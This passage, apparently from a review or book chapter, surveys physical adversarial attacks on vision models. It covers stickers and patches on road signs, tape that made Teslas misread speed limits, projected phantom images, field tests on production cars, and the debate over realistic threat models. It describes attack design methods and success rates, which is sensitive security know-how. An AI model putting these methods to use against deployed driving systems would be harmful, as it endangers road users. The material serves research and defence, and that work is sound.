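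These rates are high and cover a much wider range of distances than the experiments with printed pages did. But each stationary figure comes from only 15 viewpoints, and some of the successes were narrow. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%. The researchers also had full access to both classifiers and cropped the images to the sign by hand. When they cropped at random, keeping most of the sign in view, the "abstract art" stickers produced the chosen label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The classifiers mislabeled the sign 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

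### The dispute of 2017

A few months before the final version of the sticker experiments, Lu's group argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that physical attacks would hardly matter to a moving car. As the car approaches a sign, the sign looks larger to the camera and the viewing angle changes. A perturbation tuned to one size loses its effect at others, so the car would misread the sign only over a short stretch of road. A majority vote over successive frames would then give the right answer, especially since the car would first see the sign from far away, where the group expected the attack to be weakest.

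Besides the road test, the researchers printed perturbed stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the YOLO detector found 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, but this comparison is weak because the detector missed most of the unaltered signs.

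Another result in the same experiment counts against the argument. Perturbations made with the fast gradient sign method for a traffic-sign classifier worked better from further away. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 47% of the altered signs and 67% of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 metres, it found 7% of the altered signs and 30% of the unaltered ones. The researchers attributed this to the patterns being coarser and so easier to make out at a distance.

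None of these attacks was designed to survive a change of viewpoint. Lu's group asked whether anyone could build an attack that would, and said that if not, adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact". Expectation over transformation was one way to build such an attack. Eykholt and colleagues also demonstrated one in drive-by tests, where the classifier got most frames wrong, so a majority vote across frames would have been wrong too.

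Lu's group also objected that a car needs a detector rather than a classifier. A detector has to find the sign in the whole street scene and draw its own box around it before naming it. The group ran Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, on the stickered stop signs, and it reliably detected them. They argued that cropping the signs by hand was a poor substitute for letting the detector choose the box. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had meant to attack classifiers, and pointed to their results with random crops and to a newer version of their method that worked on detectors.

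By December, members of Lu's group had fooled detectors. For *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and used frames from 12 of them to search for a single pattern covering the sign. They took the highest stop-sign score that Faster R-CNN gave any box in each frame, and adjusted the pattern to lower the average of those scores. They then printed three of the resulting patterns, stuck them to a real sign and drove past it.

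| Pattern | Sign found, pattern added digitally | Sign found, printed pattern | Unaltered sign nearby found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, large change | 1 of 110 | 121 of 185 | 109 of 187 |
| 2, large change | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 | 77 of 159 |
| 3, extreme change | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 | 151 of 205 |

All three patterns fooled the detector in digital images, but only the third had a clear effect in print. The detector still found the sign with that pattern in 48 of 51 frames when the sky was behind it and the car was close. The unaltered sign was 20 inches across and the altered ones were 30, so the comparison probably understates the attacks' effect. When the researchers confined the pattern to a small region, as a sticker would, it worked only occasionally on stop signs, even in digital images, and never on faces.

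*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes two other attacks on detectors from this period. In one, Eykholt's group filled the entire red area of a stop sign with a pattern made to fool the detector YOLOv2, and it also worked on Faster R-CNN. The other used expectation over transformation to attack Faster R-CNN directly. But in late 2019 Wiyatno and colleagues summed up several studies as showing that adversarial road signs were not then dangerous to detectors. That was fair for stickers made to fool classifiers but too strong for patterns made to fool detectors, though those patterns had to cover much more of the sign. These results did not establish whether either kind would affect a car on sale, and researchers later tested this by trying stickers on commercial cars.

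### Hiding a person

Attacks are harder to design for people than for stop signs, which all look alike, because people differ in clothing, build and pose. Thys and colleagues tried to hide people from YOLOv2 by having them hold a printed cardboard square, about 40 centimetres across, in front of their bodies.

YOLOv2 divides the picture into a grid and proposes five boxes for each cell. Each box has an objectness score, the estimated probability that it contains any object, and a score for each object class. The researchers ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians, pasted the current patch onto every person it found, and adjusted the patch to lower the highest score. They also varied the patch's size, brightness and contrast, added noise, and rotated it by up to 20 degrees. Their objective included the smoothness and printability penalties.

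"Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras" measured how many of the people that YOLOv2 detected without a patch it still detected with one. The figure was 87% with a patch of random noise, 78% with a patch that lowered only the "person" score, and 26% with one that lowered objectness, the score for whether a region contains any object. Lowering the "person" score tended to make the detector classify the person as something else, and one patch that lowered both scores came to resemble a teddy bear.

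All these figures are for patches pasted in digitally. The researchers also filmed people holding a printed patch and wrote that it seemed "to work quite well" if held in the right position, but they gave no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. The researchers suggested that a similar pattern on a T-shirt might hide its wearer, though designing it would require simulating how cloth folds.

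Transfer has improved since. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, then tried it on a third detector, SSD. On a standard photo dataset, SSD's mean average precision was 32% with the patch and 52% with a plain white one. These figures also come from digital tests. For the printed patch, the researchers give example pictures but no rates.

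### Success by distance and angle

The 2017 dispute was about how an attack performs as the viewpoint changes, which a single success rate can't show. Benchmarks such as REAP and APRICOT use real photographs, which makes them realistic, but *AdvScene* points out that each photograph fixes the distance, angle and lighting. Its method varies these by building a three-dimensional model of a real place from many photographs, attaching the patch to an object in the model, and rendering the scene from any viewpoint.

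To check the method, its developers printed patches and stuck them to seven real objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. They took about 305 photographs of each object and classified them with a model to which they had full access. The patches produced the chosen wrong label in 45% of photographs overall, with large differences between viewpoints:

| Distance | Angle under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
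|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | no figure |

Success fell beyond 3 metres, which supports part of the 2017 argument, but it did not fall steadily with angle. The 66.9% figure is hard to explain unless the seven objects were unevenly spread across the viewpoints.

The test also exposed a flaw in the usual way of evaluating patches, which is to warp a flat picture of the patch and paste it into a photograph. For close views from more than 45 degrees, this method predicted a 60% success rate, but the real rate was 0.2%. A pasted patch stays legible at angles where a real one would not. Thys and colleagues also pasted in their patches, and rotated them only in the plane of the picture, so their 26% is weak evidence of how the patches work when a camera sees the cardboard from the side. AdvScene also erred,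 predicting 42% for frontal views beyond 3 metres when the real rate was 25%.

Its developers then compared ways of designing a patch, but only in drawn scenes. Without expectation over transformation, a patch almost never worked from viewpoints other than the one they had designed it for. Most of the improvement came from simulating changes of angle, position and size. Simulating only blur and camera noise achieved almost nothing. The smoothness penalty helped a little. The printability penalty made hardly any difference, but this is weak evidence against it because nobody printed these patches.

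In driving scenes, the patches had to hide road signs from two newer detectors. Their effect weakened faster as the viewpoint changed than it did with objects photographed from all sides. A car passes a sign on one side, so moving the camera one way could weaken a patch much more than moving it the other way. The two detectors failed at different viewpoints, even with the same scenes.

### Patches seen from the air

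*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) also compared digital and printed attacks, using patches on or around parked and moving cars. The target was a version of the detector YOLOv3 trained to find cars from above. One design was a single patch, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, on the car's roof. The other used three strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around the car.

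The strips lowered the detector's objectness score by 86% on average when pasted digitally into photographs, and the roof patch lowered it by 73%. Random patterns in the same places lowered it by 21% and 29%, respectively. Cameras viewed the printed patches from above, either from a building at about 40 metres or from a drone at about 60 metres. In the street below the building, the strips lowered the average score by 57% for one car and 25% for another. The roof patch lowered it by 66% to 80%, about the same as in the digital test. In a car park filmed by the drone, the roof patch lowered the score by 25% to 79%.

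The drop from digital to physical success is clear for the strips but not for the roof patch. According to Woo and Lee, this is because a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view, whereas strips depend on exact placement and on how the surrounding ground looks.

The comparison is rough. The digital figure is the average reduction per car, while the physical one compares average scores across different sets of frames. Woo and Lee also credit their table of physical results to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the printed patches may not be the same as the digital ones. A lower score also does not always mean that the detector misses the car. The weakest physical results were reductions of 25%, about the same as a random pattern achieved digitally.

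The digital tests clearly showed that the strips worked best with a moderate smoothness penalty. The strips lowered the score by about 80% with that penalty, by only 33% without one, and by 47% with a very heavy one, which left the patch almost a single colour.

### Visible patterns and imperceptible ones

Large patterns may also fool a model in a different way from tiny ones. Lu and colleagues took digital images of stop signs altered to fool Faster R-CNN, halved their resolution and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail. The detector then found the sign in all 10 images with small perturbations made for a single image. It found the sign in only 27 of 260 images with large perturbations made to work from many viewpoints, up from 12 before the resizing. The researchers suspected that tiny changes work by adding up across many pixels in a weighted sum, while large patterns work because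 the network recognises them as something.

Their explanation is only a hypothesis, but the difference in behaviour is large. A model that resists every change up to 8/255 may still fail when someone puts a sticker in front of it, as Brown and colleagues warned.

An attacker may be able to make a patch less obvious without making it much less effective. Brown and colleagues disguised their toaster patch as a tie-dye pattern, and it kept much of its effectiveness. In AdvScene's drawn scenes, penalizing larger changes hardly reduced the attack's success. But those patches typically covered a fifth of the object, and nobody asked viewers whether they noticed them.

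*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that effective patches on road signs tend to cover the number or symbol, where drivers look, and that they must stay there unnoticed for a long time. The patches developed in the paper follow the edge of the sign and imitate its colours, with a reported success rate of up to 90%. Even these are meant to blend in with the sign, not to make it indistinguishable from the original.

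The experiments with glasses, stickers and cardboard support the claim that someone who knows the model can often fool it with a visible, localised printed pattern, from some distances and angles. This is a different claim from the one about imperceptible changes. An attacker willing to make a visible change also has cruder options, such as knocking a sign over.

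## Tests on production cars

A production car is harder to attack than a research model. Its maker keeps the recognition software secret, so an attacker has to develop the attack on another model and rely on it transferring to the car. The car also combines many camera frames before it shows or does anything. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* that they knew of no earlier physical attack on a commercial image classifier. Between 2019 and 2021, several other teams fooled cars with stickers, tape or projected pictures. Published attacks mostly failed in a later test on four car models.

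### Altered speed-limit signs

Many cars have a camera behind the windscreen that reads speed-limit signs and shows the limit to the driver. Morgulis and colleagues, of Harman International's automotive security unit, could see what one such system reported but not how it worked. They trained their own two classifiers on photographs of German speed signs, then used expectation over transformation to design signs that fooled these classifiers.

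The researchers expected fewer than 5% of these signs to fool the car as well, so they filtered them before printing. They showed about 1,500 altered signs on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 metres away at angles of up to 45 degrees, and ran a different classifier on the photographs. They scored each sign by the share of viewpoints from which that classifier misread it, leaving out viewpoints from which it also misread the original. About 100 signs scored above 90%, and the researchers chose by hand which of them to print at full size.

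The researchers drove the car past the printed signs on a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 kilometres per hour and recorded its readings over several laps. Around 40% of the signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. Some made it report the speed limit the researchers had chosen, and others made the sign reader freeze for about a minute. The researchers counted a sign that the car ignored as a failed attack, although this result would suit an attacker who wanted to hide a speed limit.

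The researchers tested a real production car, which they did not name, but measured only how it read the signs, not how it drove. The 40% figure covers only signs that had already passed a strict filter, so it is a poor guide to how often altered signs work in general. However, an attacker could filter signs in the same way and would need only one that worked. The changes were visible because weaker ones did not survive resizing and printing. The researchers kept the changes to shades of grey and thought they could pass for wear or sun damage.

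The security company McAfee needed a much smaller alteration to fool two Teslas from 2016, a Model S and a Model X. Both read signs with a camera system from Mobileye, a supplier whose cameras were in more than 40 million vehicles by 2020. McAfee's researchers began with four stickers designed to fool their own webcam classifier. With the stickers on a 35 mph sign, the Tesla read 85. The error persisted as they removed stickers, and they ended up using a single strip of black electrical tape, about 2 inches (5 centimetres) long. The tape lengthened the middle bar of the 3 and made it look slightly more like an 8. Many people who saw the sign did not realise that anyone had altered it.

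The tape also changed how the car drove. Tesla's cruise control could adopt the speed limit the camera had read if the driver tapped a lever twice. In the test, the car then began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it got there. The attack thus worked on the whole system of a real product, but it required an old camera and an action by the driver. McAfee called the work "highly academic at this time", and Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020) reports that the company saw no serious risk to motorists.

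Computed stickers led the researchers to the tape, but anyone might have thought of it. Its success is evidence that this camera read digits badly. The test has no bearing on imperceptible perturbations, because the tape was in plain view and nobody had to calculate its exact colour or texture.

### False lanes and projected objects

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two attacks on the lane detection of a Tesla Model S, one to hide a real lane line and one to create a false one. Patches placed around a line on a real road hid it from the car. But even the smallest patches that worked were so conspicuous that the researchers expected a driver to notice them, and they concluded that an attacker would find it difficult to hide a lane with unobtrusive marks.

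Creating a false lane took much smaller changes than hiding a real one. In a digital image, three tiny squares on the road surface made the car's software detect a lane with high confidence. The researchers then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection. With Autosteer on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane and followed them towards the oncoming lane. Keen Lab reported no success rate for this test. The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained its network on many broken and partly covered lane lines. That would explain both results, since a network that can recognise a lane from fragments can still detect one that is mostly hidden, but can also mistake a few marks for a lane.

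Ben Nassi's team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel projected pictures, which they called phantoms, onto roads and other surfaces without altering any object. According to Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, a Tesla Model X braked suddenly for a projected person and drifted towards oncoming traffic when the team projected false lane markings. The team also tested a Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance device, which gave the driver the wrong speed limit after detecting a projected sign. *Phantom of the ADAS* describes how an attacker could create phantoms from a distance, with a hacked billboard or a projector on a drone.

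The projections worked at night, when they were visible. In later experiments, the team hid a stop sign in a video advertisement instead. Ben-Gurion University's *Split-Second 'Phantom' Images Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot*, a repost of a WIRED report, says the image had to appear for 0.42 seconds to fool a Tesla reliably and an eighth of a second to fool the Mobileye device. In one test, described in *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) put a stop sign into nine frames of a McDonald's advertisement, half a second in all, and played it on a 42-inch television on a campus road. A Model X driving on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. Its depth sensors should have registered no solid sign, but the car acted on the camera image.

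A driver could easily miss a stop sign that appears for half a second, but the picture is ordinary, and a person who saw it would also call it a stop sign. The network labelled it correctly and failed only to distinguish it from a real sign by the road. The phantom tests therefore provide no evidence that perturbations work on cars, even though the phantoms changed how a production car drove.

### A nearly invisible change to the wipers

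One of Keen Lab's experiments came much closer to the original finding about imperceptible changes. The Model S starts its wipers using a neural network that takes a camera image and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the windscreen is to be wet. The researchers had full control of the car's driving computer, so they could replace the camera's image with their own just before it reached the network.

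The researchers could not easily compute a gradient, so they used particle swarm optimisation, which needs only the network's output. They started with 50 random noise patterns. The car scored each one, and the computer then moved every pattern partly towards its own best version so far and partly towards the best pattern found by any of the 50. After several rounds, the score for one picture of a dry scene had risen from 0.0113 to 0.8204. The wipers started and ran very fast, although the researchers could hardly tell the altered picture from the original.

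Keen Lab's wiper test is good evidence that a production network can be as sensitive to small changes as a research model, but weak evidence of a threat, because the attacker has to control the car's computer first. With the same access, Keen Lab also steered the car with a gamepad, so an attacker would gain little by manipulating the wipers.

The researchers could not reproduce this perturbation outside the car, so they displayed textured patterns on a television in front of it and used the car's own score to find one that worked. The pattern started the wipers, as sprinkling water on the windscreen did, but it was not imperceptible, because a television showing abstract textures is easy to notice.

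### The makers' replies

McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the tape in autumn 2019, several months before publishing. Neither company planned to correct the existing cameras. Mobileye said that newer versions could deal with such signs. McAfee tried the tape on one 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera and found no effect, but it described this test as very limited. Tesla's new cars had already stopped using Mobileye's cameras and did not appear to read traffic signs at all at that time.

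MIT Technology Review reported that Tesla had corrected the flaw that let Keen Lab's researchers control the steering, but had called their attack on lane detection unrealistic. Tesla told Electrek that the wiper attack, which used a television in front of the windscreen, was "not a real-world situation that drivers would face". It added that the automatic wiper setting was still a test version and that drivers could operate the wipers themselves.

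The researchers told Threatpost that Mobileye had found "no exploit, no vulnerability, no flaw" in the phantoms, saying that the system had detected an image of a road sign and reported a road sign. Tesla at first declined to comment because the researchers had switched on an experimental stop-sign feature. The researchers replied that they had not touched the functions that made the car brake for a projected person or follow projected lanes, and that they had left the stop-sign test out of that paper. Tesla later told them that Autopilot was only for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel.

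An attentive driver is a better safeguard against some of these attacks than others. McAfee's driver noticed the car speeding up and had time to brake. A driver whose car stops without warning because of a picture shown for half a second can't do much about the car behind. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers who studied the phantom attacks, also pointed out that many people don't give the road their full attention while Autopilot is on.

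Charlie Miller, who led vehicle security at the self-driving company Cruise, objected that phantoms would not fool cars with lidar, which measures distance with laser light and would detect no object where the picture showed one. Nassi answered that a car that ignores everything its other sensors don't confirm will sometimes ignore a real obstacle. His team did not test a car with lidar, so the experiments do not settle the dispute.

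### Four cars on a rooftop

The early tests each involved one or two systems, and a team whose attack had no effect on a car would have had little reason to publish. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried other researchers' published attacks on four of the following five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They told the manufacturers the results and agreed not to reveal which four they had tested, so the paper calls them Cars 1 to 4. Car 1 recognises only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognise only speed-limit signs, and Car 2 recognises both.

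Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks, and chose three with existing evidence of physical transfer. RP2 is the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, adapted to fool detectors. The other two are SIB, from 2019, and FTE, from 2022, whose inventors had reported success against one unidentified commercial car. Nobody had released code for any of the attacks, so the researchers rebuilt all three. When they repeated the original experiments, their versions of RP2 and FTE hid signs about as often as originally reported, while their SIB hid signs 84.5% of the time, compared with the reported 60.5%.

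The researchers designed each attack twice, once on the detector YOLOv5 and once on Faster R-CNN, which gave six altered versions of each sign. They tested these on five pairings of a car with a sign it could read, for a total of 30 combinations. For each combination, they made three runs on top of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, driving the car towards the sign from about 50 metres away at 5 mph, the speed limit there. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed-limit sign. Every car displayed the unaltered signs on every run.

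Two combinations succeeded on all three runs, and the other 28 failed on all three. Both hid the stop sign from Car 2, one with RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and the other with SIB designed on YOLOv5. FTE did not fool any of the cars. In total, 6 of 90 runs succeeded, or 6.67%. The original papers had reported transfer rates on research models of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, an average of 51.6%.

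Three runs are too few to establish a rate for any one combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. But 28 complete failures are very unlikely if most of the attacks work half the time, so the general result is well supported for these cars and conditions. The results for Car 2 show that a product can be easier to fool than a research model, since RP2 had transferred less than 20% of the time in its inventors' tests.

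It is less clear how far the result extends to other cars. Wang and colleagues estimate that it applies to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by all five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands. A brand may use different cameras and software in different models, so the true share could be much smaller. They also did not try appearing attacks on the cars, or attacks that make a car mistake one sign for another, as Morgulis and colleagues had done. Few other studies have tested actual cars. Zhu and colleagues, for example, tested their 2026 patch for attacking driving systems only on research detectors.

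### Why one detection can be enough

Part of the gap between 51.6% and 6.67% exists because the two figures measure different things. The original papers mostly counted the frames in which a detector missed the sign. A driver sees only what the car displays after a whole approach, and the car may display the sign correctly even if it detects it in only one frame.

Wang and colleagues tested how long the cars retain a sign after it disappears. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame, usually retains an object for less than three seconds after the last detection. These cars kept the sign and its position until they had driven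 past it, a design the researchers call spatial memorization. Car 1 never retained its stop sign, even for 20 seconds.

With this memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each chance has a probability of 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, of working all ten times. An appearing attack that works only 10% of the time at each chance has the same 35% probability of failing all ten times, so it fools the car about 65% of the time, almost twice as often as the hiding attack.

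In practice, an attack's results at the ten moments are correlated, because neighbouring frames look much alike. If an attack worked either at all ten moments or at none, the success rates would stay at 90% for the hiding attack and 10% for the appearing one. The true rates probably lie between these figures and the ones that assume independence, so 35% is too low for the hiding attack and 65% is too high for the appearing one.

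Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into a formula that needs only ordinary measurements on a research detector. They divide the approach into n stretches of equal length and measure the attack's success rate f in each. The success rate of a hiding attack on a car with memory is then

f₁ᵏ × f₂ᵏ × … × fₙᵏ, where k = d / (n · v · t)

Here d is the distance over which the detector can find the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is how long the sign must be in view for the car to memorise it. The car covers v · t metres in that time, so d / (v · t) is the number of chances it has to memorise the sign. k is the number of chances per stretch.

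RP2 shows how large the effect can be. Against YOLOv2, the model it was designed for, it hid the sign in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% of frames in six 5-metre stretches, starting with the nearest, for an average of 56.8%. At 30 mph, if memorising a sign takes half a second, k is about 0.75 and the formula gives roughly 2%. The stretch from 5 to 10 metres, where the attack worked in only a tenth of the frames, lowers this result the most.

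The researchers averaged the formula over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and memorisation times of up to one second, for detectors that the attacker knew and for six that the attacker did not. All the signs were printed copies photographed outdoors, but the targets were research models rather than cars.

| Hiding attack | Known model, average over frames | Known model, with memory | Unknown models, average over frames | Unknown models, with memory |
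|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Against unknown models, the average with memory is 12.6%, much closer to the 6.67% measured on the cars. But the estimates are rough. With memory included, RP2 and FTE appear to do better against unknown models than against the one they were built for, which is hard to believe as a general rule.

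Memory makes appearing attacks easier. When the attacker knew the model, SIB's appearing version worked in about a third as many frames as its hiding version, but with memory included, its estimated success rate was 87.6%, compared with 45.1% for the hiding version. Against unknown models, the rates were 64.2% and 12.4%. The early demonstrations fit this pattern. Keen Lab could create a lane with a few small stickers but needed conspicuous patches to hide one, and Nassi's phantoms needed only a fraction of a second. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the four cars, and memory makes those harder.

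The slow driving probably made hiding a sign even harder. If half a second is enough to memorise a sign, a car that can detect it from 30 metres away gets four or five chances at 30 mph and about 27 at 5 mph. Many of those 27 would be nearly identical views, so the real difference is smaller, but a hiding attack that failed on the rooftop might do somewhat better on a road at normal speed.

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed. Car 1 had none and still resisted all six versions of the altered stop sign. Car 2 had it and was the only car that any attack fooled, though it too resisted every altered speed-limit sign. Differences between the makers' detectors and the research models must account for some of these results, but the makers' software is secret, so Wang and colleagues could only guess at the reasons. They suggested, for example, that the maker of Car 2 might have adjusted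 its stop-sign detection to avoid false alarms, which would make real signs easier to hide.

### From missed frames to missed stops

A car that displays a stop sign does not necessarily stop for it. An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), tested the attack's effect on the car's movements, but only in simulation and without any product on sale. The team took five published pairings of a hiding attack with a detector. They printed the altered stop signs at full size, placed them beside a real road, and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, then measured the detection rate for each of nine stretches of the approach.

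A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, and the simulator discarded detections at the measured rates. If an attack had hidden the sign in 60% of real frames at some distance, the simulated car missed it at random 60% of the time at that distance. The software that tracked objects, planned the route and controlled the car combined standard methods with parts of two existing driving systems, OpenPilot and Baidu's Apollo.

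None of the five pairings of attack and detector made the car run the stop sign in ten runs at each speed, even though four of the attacks had hidden the sign in 41% to 71% of frames on average. Only the fifth, which had hidden it in 5% of frames, had clearly failed against its detector.

The main reason is the tracker, which drops an object only after the detector has missed it in several frames in a row. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, and at 15 to 20 metres from the sign, YOLOv3 still detected the sign altered by SIB in 90.4% of frames. With Apollo's setting, the tracker drops a sign after six misses in a row. If the frames are independent, the chance that the detector misses the sign in any given six is 0.096 to the sixth power, or less than one in a million. By the time the detector started to miss the sign more often, the car would already be braking.

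The highest miss rate, RP2's 71%, also overstates the attack's effect. It is an average over all nine stretches, and by the same average YOLOv2 missed the unaltered sign about 66% of the time, including every time beyond 20 metres. The attack made a clear difference only within 10 metres, when a car at these speeds should already be braking. RP2's 56.8% in the table above also overstates the effect, because two of its six stretches lie beyond 20 metres.

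Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's movement. Earlier designers had trained their patterns equally on signs of every size. As a car approaches at a steady speed, however, the sign appears small for a long time and large only briefly. Because the sign's size in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². A sign 30 pixels across should therefore count four times as much in training as one 60 pixels across. The researchers also ignored distances at which the attack could not change the outcome, because the car was too close to stop or the detector could not yet find the sign.

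Together the two changes raised the share of test runs in which the car failed to stop from zero to about 70%, averaged over the speeds at which it reliably stopped for an unaltered sign. FTE designed for YOLOv5 succeeded in every run at 35 mph but in only 10% at 25 mph, even after a further adjustment to the pattern. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector in every case.

The rest of the driving system does not always correct for a model's errors. An existing T-shirt pattern, meant to hide its wearer from a detector, caused a collision in 47% of simulated runs before the researchers changed it and in 82% afterwards. They added the patterns digitally to real footage for that test. The simulated car was easier to fool than three of the four cars on the rooftop because it had only a tracker that drops a sign within a few frames, while those three kept a sign in memory for at least a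 minute. The rooftop tests did not include the redesigned signs.

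## The argument that the norm-bounded threat model was unrealistic

Tests on cars measure how well an attack works, but not whether someone who wanted to fool a car, or any other product, would have a reason to keep the change small. Gilmer and colleagues looked for such a reason in 2018 and did not find a convincing one. They criticised papers that propose defences against small perturbations on security grounds, but did not dispute that such perturbations fool classifiers. One of them, Ian Goodfellow, co-wrote the 2013 paper by Szegedy's group.

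In outline, their argument has four premises:

1. A defence improves security only if it hinders someone who might really attack.
2. Under the standard rules, the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only within ε.
3. Real attackers can usually choose their own input, change it visibly, or get what they want without fooling the model at all.
4. Resistance to changes within ε does not bring resistance to other changes, and it often costs accuracy on ordinary pictures.

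They concluded that a high score under the standard rules is no evidence that a product is more secure. Researchers who cite security should therefore model a real attacker, and others should give another reason for studying small changes. The argument depends mostly on premise 3, an empirical claim. The evidence for it is a survey of plausible attacks, and a good counterexample would weaken it.

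### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit to the model.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation: a given input, changed so that nobody can tell it from the original | Laboratory pictures such as the panda labelled a gibbon, but no compelling real case |
| Content-preserving perturbation: a given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
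| Non-suspicious input: anything that a person would take for a real input | Someone banned from a site disguises his face while guards look out for odd behaviour |
| Content-constrained input: anything that carries the necessary content | A spammer writes any message that delivers the advertisement |
| Unconstrained input: anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

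Someone pirating a boxing match has to start from a particular video, but his viewers want him to succeed and will tolerate cropping or a large border. A spammer has no original to stay close to, so there is no perturbation to measure.

The researchers looked for a real product whose attackers would be limited to imperceptible changes, and found none. In many of their cases, a subtler change would help the attacker, because it would be easier to deny or would work for longer before anyone noticed. But if a subtle change failed, the attacker could try an obvious one. This finding, from 2018, does not show that imperceptible changes are useless, and people have since found some uses for them.

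### Easier ways to the same result

An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over works from every angle and in any light, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Gilmer and colleagues therefore saw no obvious benefit in a classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less well.

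Comparing a subtle attack on a road sign with knocking the sign down slightly understates the advantages of subtlety. Other drivers will notice a fallen sign and somebody will put it back up, whereas a small sticker might stay for weeks. A fallen sign also endangers everyone at the junction, which would not suit an attacker who wanted to harm only automated cars. But a sticker that people overlook has the same advantages as an imperceptible change, so the attacker doesn't need the change to be imperceptible. The attacker's motive is also unclear. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, remarks that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

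Papers on defences had suggested other targets, and Gilmer and colleagues found similar problems with them. In each case a person may check the result, and a perturbation designed for the model does nothing to deceive that person. A driver might alter his number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a misread plate can lead to a human review. A clear spray that overexposes the photograph would defeat the reviewer too. Someone who wears patterned glasses to pass a face-recognition checkpoint still has to get past the guard, while a good prosthetic mask might fool both the system and the guard. A forger could perturb a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount, but the bank would reverse the payment once a teller compared the image with the transaction.

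### The one-pixel shift and the "lines" attack

Even if an attacker did need to hide his changes, a norm would be a poor measure of what he can do. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 0, 0, 255, 255, a sharp edge between black and white. After a shift to the right, it becomes 0, 0, 0, 255. The third value has changed by 255, so the L-infinity norm of the change is more than 60 times a limit of 4, although few people would notice the shift. Raising the limit to 255 would allow this change, but it would also allow every other possible picture.

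Gilmer and colleagues also tested premise 4 on a handwritten-digit classifier that a group led by Aleksander Madry had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. Nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line across the digit at a random angle, which left the digit readable. They used no knowledge of the model or its training data, and the classifier made its first mistake after a median of six queries. In a second attack, they altered only the background more than two pixels from the bright strokes, and the classifier had no resistance to it.

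The result shows that a good score within ε may reveal little about how a classifier handles crude changes. It is not a flaw in the defence, because Madry's group never claimed that it would resist lines. A defender who knew about the lines could probably train the classifier to ignore them, but an attacker could then draw something else. Gilmer and colleagues proposed testing for this by withholding whole families of harmless changes from training and measuring accuracy on them.

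### The test-set attack and Goodfellow's dissent

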